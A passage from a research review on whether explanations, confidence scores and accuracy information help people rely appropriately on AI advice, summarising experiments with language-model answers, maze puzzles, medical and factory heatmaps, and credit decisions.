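| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | People with AI against people alone | +0.53 |
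| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.35 |

The numbers are in standard deviations, so +0.53 means performance with AI was about half a standard deviation above performance without it. None of the four isolates the effect of an explanation.

In the 2026 analysis, the advantage of working with AI over working alone was larger in experiments where the AI explained itself (p = 0.002). However, this compares separate groups of experiments, which may differ in much besides explanations. AI also helped people more when it was better than they were at the task. If the AIs that explained themselves also tended to be stronger, their ability could account for the larger advantage. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, did not correct it for the number of comparisons, and say that it cannot establish causes.

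Alufaisan and colleagues found that people with explained predictions clearly beat people with no AI on the income task. They point out that, without a group that saw only predictions, they could reasonably have concluded that the explanations had helped.

The new analysis also excludes studies of simple predictive models, and therefore much of the older research on explanations. It pools measures as different as speed, accuracy and creative quality. The 2022 meta-analysis is still more relevant to how explanations affect the accuracy of decisions, although it predates most experiments with explanations written by language models.

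### Language-model answers to factual questions

Language models usually give reasons without being asked, and the reasons are fluent whether the answer is right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how much those reasons matter. They had 308 American adults each answer eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

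The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. They then tidied each explanation into a single paragraph of similar form. Wrong answers therefore had supporting arguments just as right ones did, and the explanations did not necessarily describe how a model had reached the answer.

When answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. On such questions, the wrong answer tends to look more plausible.

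The rise was larger for correct answers, so discrimination improved from −11.0 to −4.6 points. Each rate is based on 308 answers, which gives that improvement a margin of error of about nine points, and the paper reports no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong answers. Accuracy across these questions rose from 44.5% to 47.7%. If people had followed the advice at the same rates when Theta was right 80% of the time, explanations would have raised their accuracy from about 58% to 66%. Most of that gain would have come from following a good adviser more often.

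On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well each response justified its answer. Explanations raised the rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for correct answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so people found the case for a wrong answer about as good as the case for a right one. Explanations also made them more confident in both situations, and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28% for correct answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones.

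They did not spend much longer on the task either. When the advice was correct, an explanation added about two seconds to an average of just over a minute. That is far less time than it takes to read a paragraph, so people must have skimmed the explanation or spent less time thinking for themselves.

The study design may have exaggerated the effect, because each participant saw both explained and unexplained answers, which could have made the unexplained ones look deficient. In the exit questionnaire, 28 people wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it came without an explanation. People who saw only unexplained answers might have trusted them more.

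### More persuasive explanations

If explanations work by persuading people, better rhetoric should make people follow the advice more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 online participants in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. The tasks were to predict whether someone earned more than a set income and whether a student would pass a course. Predictions by the language model GPT-4o were right roughly 72% to 76% of the time on income and 67% to 69% on students.

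One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw an explanation, which was neutral for one group, mildly persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned after each whether they had been right.

Only the neutral explanation raised the follow rate significantly above the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The mildly persuasive style came close, and the effect weakened with the extreme style. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the model more as the explanations became more persuasive. None of the three styles changed accuracy significantly.

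The experiment found no effect on accuracy, but it could easily have missed the gain that greater compliance alone would bring. With a model that is right about 70% of the time, following its advice five percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, raises accuracy by only two points. Each group made about 1,600 decisions, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups was around three points.

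Separating responses to right and wrong advice is more informative, though Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis. People who saw only predictions followed correct ones more often than wrong ones. With explanations, people followed both more often, but the increase for wrong advice was as large as for correct advice, and larger in some conditions. About 30% of people with predictions alone scored higher than the AI, as did 31% with neutral explanations and 23% with each of the two persuasive styles. These differences were not significant.

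### Used-car prices

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed data on how often people followed advice. The researchers asked 240 German-speaking adults with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable or too high. Three independent experts determined the right answers. The researchers chose listings so that advice from the language model GPT-5.1 was right on 75% of them. Each person judged 16 cars and received no feedback.

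Half the participants also saw an explanation of one or two sentences. Separately, half saw two more verdicts from the model, one based only on the car's photographs and one based only on its specifications. Among all participants, those who saw explanations followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those who did not, a significant difference. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%, but this difference was not significant.

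Accuracy rose by 2.9 points (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test). By the accuracy formula, about two of those points come from following the advice more often. The remaining point comes from an increase in discrimination from 9.9 to 12.3 points, but the effects of explanations on following right and wrong advice did not differ significantly. The estimate for wrong advice is also imprecise because it rests on 480 decisions in each group. Explanations could have raised over-reliance by as much as eight points or lowered it by as much as four.

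The comparison that matches the other experiments leaves out everyone who saw the two extra verdicts. In it, both follow rates rose by about four points:

| What people saw | Algorithm's accuracy | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 50% | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Kim and colleagues: with explanation | 50% | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
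| Mishra and colleagues: advice only | 75% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 |
| Mishra and colleagues: with explanation | 75% | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 |

The used-car result is close to what pure persuasion would produce. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 63.9%, which was not a significant gain. Accepting all the advice would have given 75%. Across all the groups, participants rejected correct advice on 20.8% of listings and wrong advice on 9.7%, so overruling the model lowered their accuracy overall.

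Explanations sometimes change how people respond to correct advice but not to wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues compare their findings with the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which highlighted words led people to adopt more correct advice without making them worse at resisting wrong advice. This pattern improves people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, but they still make as many mistakes as before when the algorithm is wrong.

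### Do people respond to the reasons or to their presence?

One proposed mechanism is that people treat the presence of reasons as a sign of competence. An adviser who gives reasons seems to have thought about the question, and a listener who is busy or unsure may not check whether the reasons are good. If so, an explanation persuades people much as a general assurance does, and even an empty explanation should persuade them.

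The idea has a precedent in social psychology. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of people waiting at a photocopier. People agreed more often when given a reason, even if the reason was only that the person had to make copies. This empty reason no longer helped when the person had a larger stack to copy.

Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with software. Thirty people, in three groups, used a prototype that recommended meals with no explanation, a real one or a placebo. People reported similar trust with real and placebo explanations, but the sample was too small to show that the two are equally effective. The researchers also measured stated trust, not whether people followed wrong recommendations or made better choices. The random heatmap in Lai and Tan's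 experiment is stronger evidence on behaviour, since it made people follow the algorithm's advice more often.

The extra verdicts in the used-car experiment were close to another placebo. Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the model was right 75% of the time whether its photograph-based and specification-based verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no sign that the advice was right. Yet when people could see that the two verdicts agreed, they followed correct advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, and wrong advice 75.0% of the time instead of 62.5%. Seeing the verdicts disagree had almost no effect. Participants could not have known that agreement was uninformative, and in many real systems relying on it would be reasonable. Still, the result shows that supporting detail can persuade people to follow advice even when it is no indication of whether the advice is right.

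Other findings also fit the mechanism. Kim and colleagues' participants rated the quality of explanations the same whether the answers were right or wrong. In Marusich and colleagues' study, stronger rhetoric did not increase compliance, as one would expect if having an explanation mattered more than what it said. In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, where everyone already knew the AI's approximate accuracy, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

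The mere presence of an explanation cannot fully account for people following the AI more, however. Alufaisan and colleagues showed rules on every trial, and these did not make people follow the AI more. Marusich and colleagues' neutral explanations did raise the follow rate, even though both studies gave feedback after each decision, which might have overridden any impression of competence. Perhaps a paragraph of fluent prose suggests competence in a way that a terse rule does not. People also pay some attention to an explanation's content. Kim and colleagues found that people followed wrong answers less when the explanation contradicted itself.

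A second mechanism would produce many of the same results. Most explanations list only the evidence for the algorithm's answer. A person who reads three good reasons to think a review is fake, and none to think it is genuine, may reasonably move towards "fake" without judging the algorithm's competence. People would also follow wrong advice more often, because there is usually some evidence for a wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues note earlier psychological findings that explanations lead listeners to agree even when the explanations are wrong.

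An experiment could test whether explanations work by signalling competence or as one-sided evidence. It would give people a real explanation, an empty one or none, and tell half of each group how accurate the algorithm is. If explanations signal competence, the empty one should work nearly as well as the real one, and both should lose most of their effect on people who know the accuracy. If they work as one-sided evidence, only the real explanation should change decisions, and it should still do so when people know the accuracy.

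Many explanations may also contain too little information to help anyone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments to estimate how much information each explanation could add about the right answer, beyond what the person's own judgement already reflected. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, even an ideally attentive reader could have gained almost nothing from the explanations. People can read such a text for themselves, and highlighting its emotional words adds nothing new.

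### Trained people and wrong advice

Most of these participants were online workers with no special knowledge of the task. A doctor or a recruiter might be better at recognizing when an algorithm's reasons are bad.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how explanations affected the way 457 American hospital clinicians responded to AI advice. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the advice came from a standard model and the rest from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to favour pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, shown as heatmaps over the chest X-ray.

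Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. Explanations therefore reduced the loss by about two points, a difference that was not significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points). This test should have favoured explanations, because a heatmap could show a clinician that a biased model was relying on a part of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis.

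Cecil and colleagues (2024) similarly found that wrong advice consistently made people's hiring decisions worse and that explanations did not reduce the damage. Their paper, *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice in a personnel selection task*, reports five experiments in which 1,403 students and human-resources employees received both correct and incorrect advice about candidates. Three of the experiments varied whether the advice came with an explanation, using heatmaps in two and charts in the third.

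One kind of explanation made over-reliance worse in an eye-care study. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), 87 optometrists decided how urgently patients needed to see a specialist. Alone, they were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right on 80% of the cases. Optometrists who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with it in 77% of the cases where it was wrong. Those who also saw which measurements had most influenced the prediction agreed in 92% of such cases (p = 0.02). Both groups were significantly more accurate than optometrists without AI, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from each other. Because the AI was wrong in only one case in five, 15 points more agreement with its mistakes lowers accuracy by only three points, and following more of its correct advice can easily make up for that.

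*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which expert dermatologists, too, were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice. Collecting the AI's and the dermatologists' judgements independently and then combining them raised accuracy by three points. The same method beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons across several data sets. It did worse on Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance and so had little to contribute.

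Explanations can help experts. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers looking for faulty products and radiologists looking for lung lesions were more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's prediction alone. In both tasks, the heatmap showed them a spot they could inspect themselves.

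## When explanations help people catch an algorithm's errors

The best argument for explaining individual predictions is that only information about the particular case can show people which advice to reject. The Sydney students who judged moving dots could often tell when they needed help, but when they asked for it on a hard display, they accepted most of the algorithm's answers, right or wrong. An explanation might have helped them recognise the wrong ones.

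For an explanation to do this, it must look different when the advice is wrong. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time, and a reader finds a flaw in 5% of the explanations for correct advice and 80% of the explanations for wrong advice. When the reader finds a flaw, the probability that the advice is wrong is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 80%

In a task with two possible answers, a reader who rejects the advice whenever the explanation is flawed will be right 92% of the time. If flaws are equally common in explanations of right and wrong advice, the chance that the advice is wrong is still 20% after the reader finds a flaw, so reading the explanations doesn't improve accuracy. Kim and colleagues' participants were close to this second case, since they found the arguments for wrong answers as good as the arguments for right ones.

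The reader must also be able to recognise the flaw, which may require some knowledge of the task. Checking the explanation must take less effort than solving the problem alone, or the reader might as well ignore the algorithm.

### Fok and Weld's argument about verification

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's recommendation. Their standard for success is complementary performance, which means that people working with the AI must outscore both people alone and the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues set the same test for appropriate reliance.

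Fok and Weld's main example is an AI that says a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which seem slow to solve but have solutions that are quick to check.

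Even a bad algorithm can be useful if people can easily verify its answers. In another of their examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people see exactly when it is right. A person who is 80% accurate alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and a person who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%. If they were told only, truthfully, that the AI is 10% accurate, they would sensibly ignore its answers and gain nothing.

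Fok and Weld give two reasons why feature-based explanations, the most common kind in experiments, rarely expose errors. First, an AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. For example, it might call a film review positive and highlight the praise for the special effects, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. Second, an AI can reach a correct answer for a bad reason, and a person who notices this may reject the answer. At best, they still have to solve the problem from scratch.

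The same kind of highlighting works well for some questions. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer. A justification that the AI constructed afterwards is just as useful if people can check it.

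People can often verify an algorithm's answer only in part. If a drawn route crosses a wall, that route fails, but another may work. Nobody can verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tests from earlier papers. In the five where they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score also outperformed both.

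The match looks almost too close, and it depends on how Fok and Weld classified the explanations. They did so after the results were known, and they describe verifiability as a matter of degree, which left room for judgement. If people call an explanation verifiable because it helped, no result could count against the theory. One later result fits the theory poorly. Fok and Weld class written arguments about law-school logic questions as unverifiable, yet Cohen and colleagues found a large gain from AI-written explanations of such questions.

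### Mazes that are easy or hard to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) directly tested their suspicion that explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. Across five studies, 731 online participants tried to find which of a maze's four possible exits was the true one, with suggestions from a simulated AI.

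The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot tests. Participants practised first alone and then with the AI. They learned after each practice maze whether they were right, but got no such feedback in the main test. The researchers also did not state the AI's accuracy, because they knew this would affect trust.

The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. The path was a valid route if the suggestion was right, but went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong. The explanation for a wrong suggestion therefore always contained a visible sign of the error, which few real explanations do.

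**Study 1** varied the difficulty of the task by using mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Half of the 340 participants saw the highlighted path. Participants who didn't see it accepted wrong suggestions more often in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. The path made no detectable difference to over-reliance in easy or medium mazes, but reduced it in hard ones. It also improved accuracy in the hard mazes, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

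In **Study 2**, the explanation was harder to use. A new group of 170 people got the path in words, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path highlighted, in both medium and hard mazes. They did no better or worse than people with no explanation. That result counts against the idea that any explanation makes people trust an AI more, at least when the explanation is a long list of directions.

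**Study 3** made the errors more obvious. For 15 people working on hard mazes, the highlighting turned blue from the point where the path went through a wall. None of them accepted a wrong suggestion. For another 16 people, the path stopped at the wall, and the researchers could not tell whether this worked better than the ordinary highlighting. Both groups were small. The blue highlighting also marked the error directly, and an AI that could detect its own illegal move would usually be able to correct it.

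In Study 4, 114 people worked on hard mazes, earning one cent for each correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. The highlighted path again reduced over-reliance.

Study 5 measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment until participants had no clear preference. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

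Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort. A simple calculation shows how such a choice could work. Suppose a correct answer is worth *b* and the algorithm is right with probability *a*. Solving the problem alone takes effort *s* and checking the explanation takes effort *c*, both measured in the same units as *b*. For simplicity, suppose also that checking always reveals any error and solving always gives the right answer.

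- Accepting every suggestion earns *a·b* on average.
- Solving every problem alone earns *b* − *s*.
- Checking every explanation, and solving the problem only when the suggestion turns out to be wrong, earns *b* − *c* − (1 − *a*)·*s*.

Checking is better than accepting every suggestion when *c* is less than (1 − *a*)·(*b* − *s*), and better than solving every problem oneself when *c* is less than *a·s*. Suppose a correct answer is worth 50 cents (*b*), solving a problem costs 20 cents of effort (*s*) and the algorithm is right 80% of the time (*a*). Checking is then best if it costs less than 6 cents (*c*), and accepting every suggestion is best if it costs more. People who cared only about the money would also stop checking if a correct answer earned them just one cent.

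The calculation also suggests that an assurance of high accuracy could lead sensible people to stop reading explanations. If they learn that the algorithm is right 95% of the time, checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1.5 cents, because there are fewer errors to find. The maze studies could not test this because no participant knew the AI's accuracy.

People in a hurry may prefer a general assurance of quality to an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Even people who have time may not ask for an explanation. *Explaining Away AI Insights*, from Smith School of Business, describes an experiment in which 363 business students set the rent for a fictional holiday apartment and received a recommendation from a human or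 an AI adviser. Only half asked for an explanation, and students were less likely to ask the AI than the human. Many of those who asked kept their original price, although every recommendation would have raised their expected revenue.

### Heatmaps on circuit boards and X-rays

The maze experiments used an artificial task, and the path in them never misled anyone who checked it. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner and colleagues tested real explanations on people doing their usual work. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects such as a missing component. In a separate experiment, 113 American radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one lesion.

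All participants saw a score from 0 to 100 for each image. A score below 90 meant the AI suspected a defect or lesion. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap. In the factory it marked where the AI suspected a defect, and on the X-rays it marked the regions that mattered most to the AI's prediction. The researchers told participants that the AI could make mistakes, but not how accurate it was.

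The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items and the share of sound items that people classified correctly. It gives the 28 faulty boards as much weight as the 172 sound ones. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% for the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% for the radiologists. Both gains were significant, and neither group took longer with the heatmaps.

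| What people saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 |
| Factory workers: score and heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 |
| Radiologists: score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 |
| Radiologists: score and heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 |

Factory workers with heatmaps followed more correct advice and rejected more wrong advice than those without, and both differences were significant. Greater trust in the AI could explain the first difference but not the second. Judging from the percentages, workers with heatmaps accepted about 4 of the 130 wrong predictions they saw, compared with about 15 of 110 for the other workers.

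Most of the workers' gain nevertheless came from following correct advice, because the AI made so few mistakes. Its reported scores imply that it misjudged only 5 of the 200 boards. With every board counted equally, the workers' accuracy rose from about 93.3% to 98.6%. About 5 points of that gain came from accepting more correct predictions, and less than 0.3 came from rejecting more wrong ones.

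A credible statement that the AI was 97.5% accurate might therefore have produced much of the same benefit as the heatmaps. A worker who accepted every prediction would have had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, seven points above the average for workers without heatmaps. But 73% of the workers with heatmaps outperformed the AI, which they could not have done by accepting every prediction.

The radiologists, by contrast, followed more correct advice with the heatmaps but also accepted more wrong advice. The seven-point increase in wrong advice accepted could be chance, since the margin of error is about eight points with five mistaken predictions per radiologist, and the paper reports no test of the increase. The results show no sign that the heatmaps helped radiologists catch the AI's errors.

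Radiologists with heatmaps did better because they raised fewer false alarms. Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions. The reported figures imply that radiologists without heatmaps saw lesions in about 32% of the healthy X-rays, and that heatmaps reduced this to about 23%. The AI alone raised false alarms on only 7% of healthy X-rays, but it missed two of the seven with lesions. Senoner and colleagues suggest that radiologists were cautious because missing a lesion has worse consequences than a false alarm. The heatmaps may have reassured them that an X-ray was clear. A statement of the AI's accuracy might have done the same, but the experiment did not test one.

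The circuit boards were probably easier to check. Each worker had a reference image of a board without defects, so when the heatmap marked a spot, the worker could compare it with the reference and see whether a component was missing. Three of the AI's five errors were false alarms, which workers could correct by glancing at the marked spot. The comparison also didn't take much expertise. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points when Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers who had no factory experience.

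Radiologists have no such reference for a faint shadow on an X-ray. The heatmap shows them where to look, but they still have to decide what they are seeing. This may also be why heatmaps helped the hospital clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment so little, since looking more closely at one part of an image may not be enough to make a diagnosis.

### When people know something the algorithm does not

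People can sometimes correct an algorithm without any explanation of its individual predictions. Suppose a shop's algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for a product, but the manager knows a promotion will add 60. To correct the forecast, the manager needs to know only whether the algorithm has already counted the promotion. A list of the information the algorithm uses would show this for every product.

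In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked participants to forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. For some products, participants had useful information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers expected people to use what they call naïve advice weighting, which means taking a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, with the same weight every time.

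In the example, a manager who always splits the difference would rely on the algorithm too much for the promoted product, lowering their own forecast of 160 to 130, which is 30 too low. The same manager would rely on it too little for a product they have no special knowledge about. The algorithm might forecast 100 and the manager 80, and splitting the difference would give 90, which is 10 below the better-informed forecast.

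The first experiment confirmed the tendency, which increased forecasting errors by 20% to 61%. In the second, the researchers told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them. People became better at deciding when and how to depart from its forecasts, and their errors fell by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards using their private information only to adjust the algorithm's forecast. Errors fell by 34%.

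The list of features improved people's judgement of individual cases because the participants supplied the case-specific information themselves. The list was neither an individualised explanation, since it was the same for every forecast, nor a general assurance, since it contained nothing about how well the algorithm performs. A stated accuracy could not have replaced it, because knowing how often an algorithm is right does not show people what it has overlooked.

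General information about how a model works seems less useful when people have nothing to add. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 participants predicted how many bikes a rental scheme would rent out in a given hour. All of them were told that the model was off by 80 bikes on average, where average demand was 190. Some also saw graphs of how the model's forecast changed with temperature, time of day and four other features.

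The graphs did not significantly increase people's willingness to use the model, and people who saw them made only slightly more accurate forecasts. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts did make them more willing to use it. The model used the same six features that participants could see, so learning what it took into account could not show them that it lacked information they had. Participants also knew its average error, so the graphs could add less reassurance. However, the experiment split 280 people into six groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

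### When a simple method disappoints people

Learning how an algorithm works can also put people off good advice. In *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues gave laboratory participants advice from a simple algorithm that was optimal for their forecasting task, but explained its principles to only one group. That group understood the algorithm better, but valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts.

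No method could have done better than the algorithm, so the explanation had no avoidable errors to reveal. The explanation could have improved forecasts only by making people follow the advice more closely, but it made them follow it less closely. People seem to have judged the algorithm by how sophisticated it looked.

Later experiments support this reading. In *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice from algorithms that differed in complexity and in how much the researchers revealed about them. The effect of transparency depended on whether people thought the algorithm was complex enough for the task. Those who thought it too simple used its advice much less. The researchers describe the relationship as a plateau, so seeming too complex does not have the same effect.

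Most explanations in the experiments with wrong advice made people follow an algorithm more. The forecasting results show that explanations can also make people follow an algorithm less, which can lower accuracy when the advice is good. A credible record of the simple method's performance would address people's doubts about it more directly than a description of how it works.

### Faulty credit decisions

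The largest test of whether explanations expose errors comes from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 British adults five imaginary credit applications. Participants read the applicant's details, the algorithm's decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct answers and knew the algorithm could make mistakes.

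Two of the five decisions were correct, one an approval and the other a rejection. The other three wrongly rejected the applicant, each for a different reason:

- The algorithm used wrong data. It counted a debt-collection account that did not appear in the applicant's details.
- The algorithm relied on one fact. It rejected someone because of past debt collection, ignoring an income of £180,000 and low use of existing credit.
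- The algorithm left out relevant facts. It took no account of an applicant's income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average for past applicants, but did not show how the algorithm used them. Another listed only the features the algorithm considered, with their importance and whether each helped or hurt the application. A third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision.

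| Explanation | Caught wrong data | Caught reliance on one fact | Caught missing facts | Felt confident about challenging errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data available | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Features considered | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Combination | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| Combination and rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

Information about the algorithm's reasoning helped participants slightly when the data was wrong but hurt them considerably with the other two errors. Participants could check the data by comparing the explanation with the applicant's details, and a shorter list may have made the mismatch easier to spot. They could not check the algorithm's logic this way and had to decide for themselves whether someone with a very high income was likely to miss a payment.

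Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw a rule in the more detailed explanations may have checked whether the algorithm had followed it, when they should have asked whether the rule was any good. Adding the rule to the combined explanation lowered the share of people who caught the algorithm's reliance on one fact from 71% to 59%, and did not change how people judged the two correct decisions.

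The rates in the table imply that people followed about 27% of the wrong decisions when they saw only the available data, and about 39% when they saw the combined explanation with the rule. They followed about 95% of the correct decisions either way, so the gap between how often they followed correct and wrong decisions shrank by about 12 points. People who saw more of the algorithm's reasoning were also more confident that they could challenge its mistakes, and more of them thought they had enough information.

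Belton and colleagues gave every group an explanation and told no group how accurate the algorithm was. Their results show that some explanations are worse than others, but not whether any of them is better than no explanation or better than an assurance. Each type of error appeared in only one application, so part of the pattern may reflect those particular applicants. The researchers used a simplified model of missed payments to decide which rejections were mistaken, and real lenders might not accept that standard.

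## Confidence scores and feedback compared with explanations

In the credit experiment, people caught fewer of the algorithm's reasoning errors when they saw more of its reasoning. Confidence scores for individual predictions and feedback on the correct answers might help people judge an algorithm's reliability without explaining its predictions.

### What a calibrated score can add

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the algorithm is right. For example, the algorithm should be right in about 80% of the cases it scores at 80%.

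Suppose an algorithm is right 75% of the time. It gives half of its predictions a calibrated confidence score of 90% and the other half a calibrated score of 60%. A person who is also right 75% of the time, on both halves, gains nothing from a general assurance, because following every prediction gives the same accuracy as ignoring them all. With the scores, this person can follow the predictions scored at 90% and keep their own answer on the rest, which gives an accuracy of (90% + 75%) / 2 = 82.5%.

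The benefit disappears if the same cases are hard for both the person and the algorithm. Someone who is right on 85% of the cases where the algorithm is confident and 55% of the others should follow it on every case and score 75%, as they could with only a general assurance of its quality.

A calibrated score can also be useless. If an algorithm that is right 75% of the time gave every prediction a score of 75%, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but would contain no more information than a statement of its overall accuracy.

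### Scores and explanations in the same task

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested both confidence scores and explanations for individual predictions. Online workers read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker judged 40 cases, spread evenly across the algorithm's confidence levels, from 50% to near certainty. The algorithm was right on 75% of the cases, and people alone were right on about 65%.

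Half of the 72 participants in the first experiment saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the algorithm is right about similar people. Participants answered first and then chose whether to submit their own answer or the algorithm's. Those who saw scores chose the algorithm's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often when its confidence was below 60%. The others chose it about equally often at every confidence level. The scores had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to use the algorithm's answer before seeing it.

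The scores therefore improved calibration to the case but did not significantly change final accuracy. Each side of the comparison had 1,440 decisions, so the margin of error is about three percentage points. Zhang and colleagues point out that people were less accurate than the algorithm at every level of confidence, like the second person in the example. Participants had no better answer of their own when the algorithm's confidence was low, and they usually agreed with it already when its confidence was high.

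To give half the participants an advantage, the researchers had them work with an algorithm that did not use marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and told them so. This made no significant difference to how often they chose the algorithm's answer. Leaving out marital status lowered the algorithm's accuracy on a separate test set only slightly, from 84% to 83%.

A second experiment replaced the score with an explanation, a chart showing how far each fact pushed the prediction towards a high or low income. People who saw the chart chose the algorithm's answer about as often as people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.66), and significantly less often than people who saw the scores. Their choices did not vary with the algorithm's confidence, although the chart could in principle reveal uncertainty, because no fact may stand out when the algorithm is unsure. Final accuracy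 did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.46), and was if anything lower with the chart.

Only nine people saw the chart, and each comparison group also had nine. With 360 decisions per group, the margin of error for accuracy is about seven points, so the chart could have meaningfully raised or lowered accuracy. The study is more informative about scores than about explanations.

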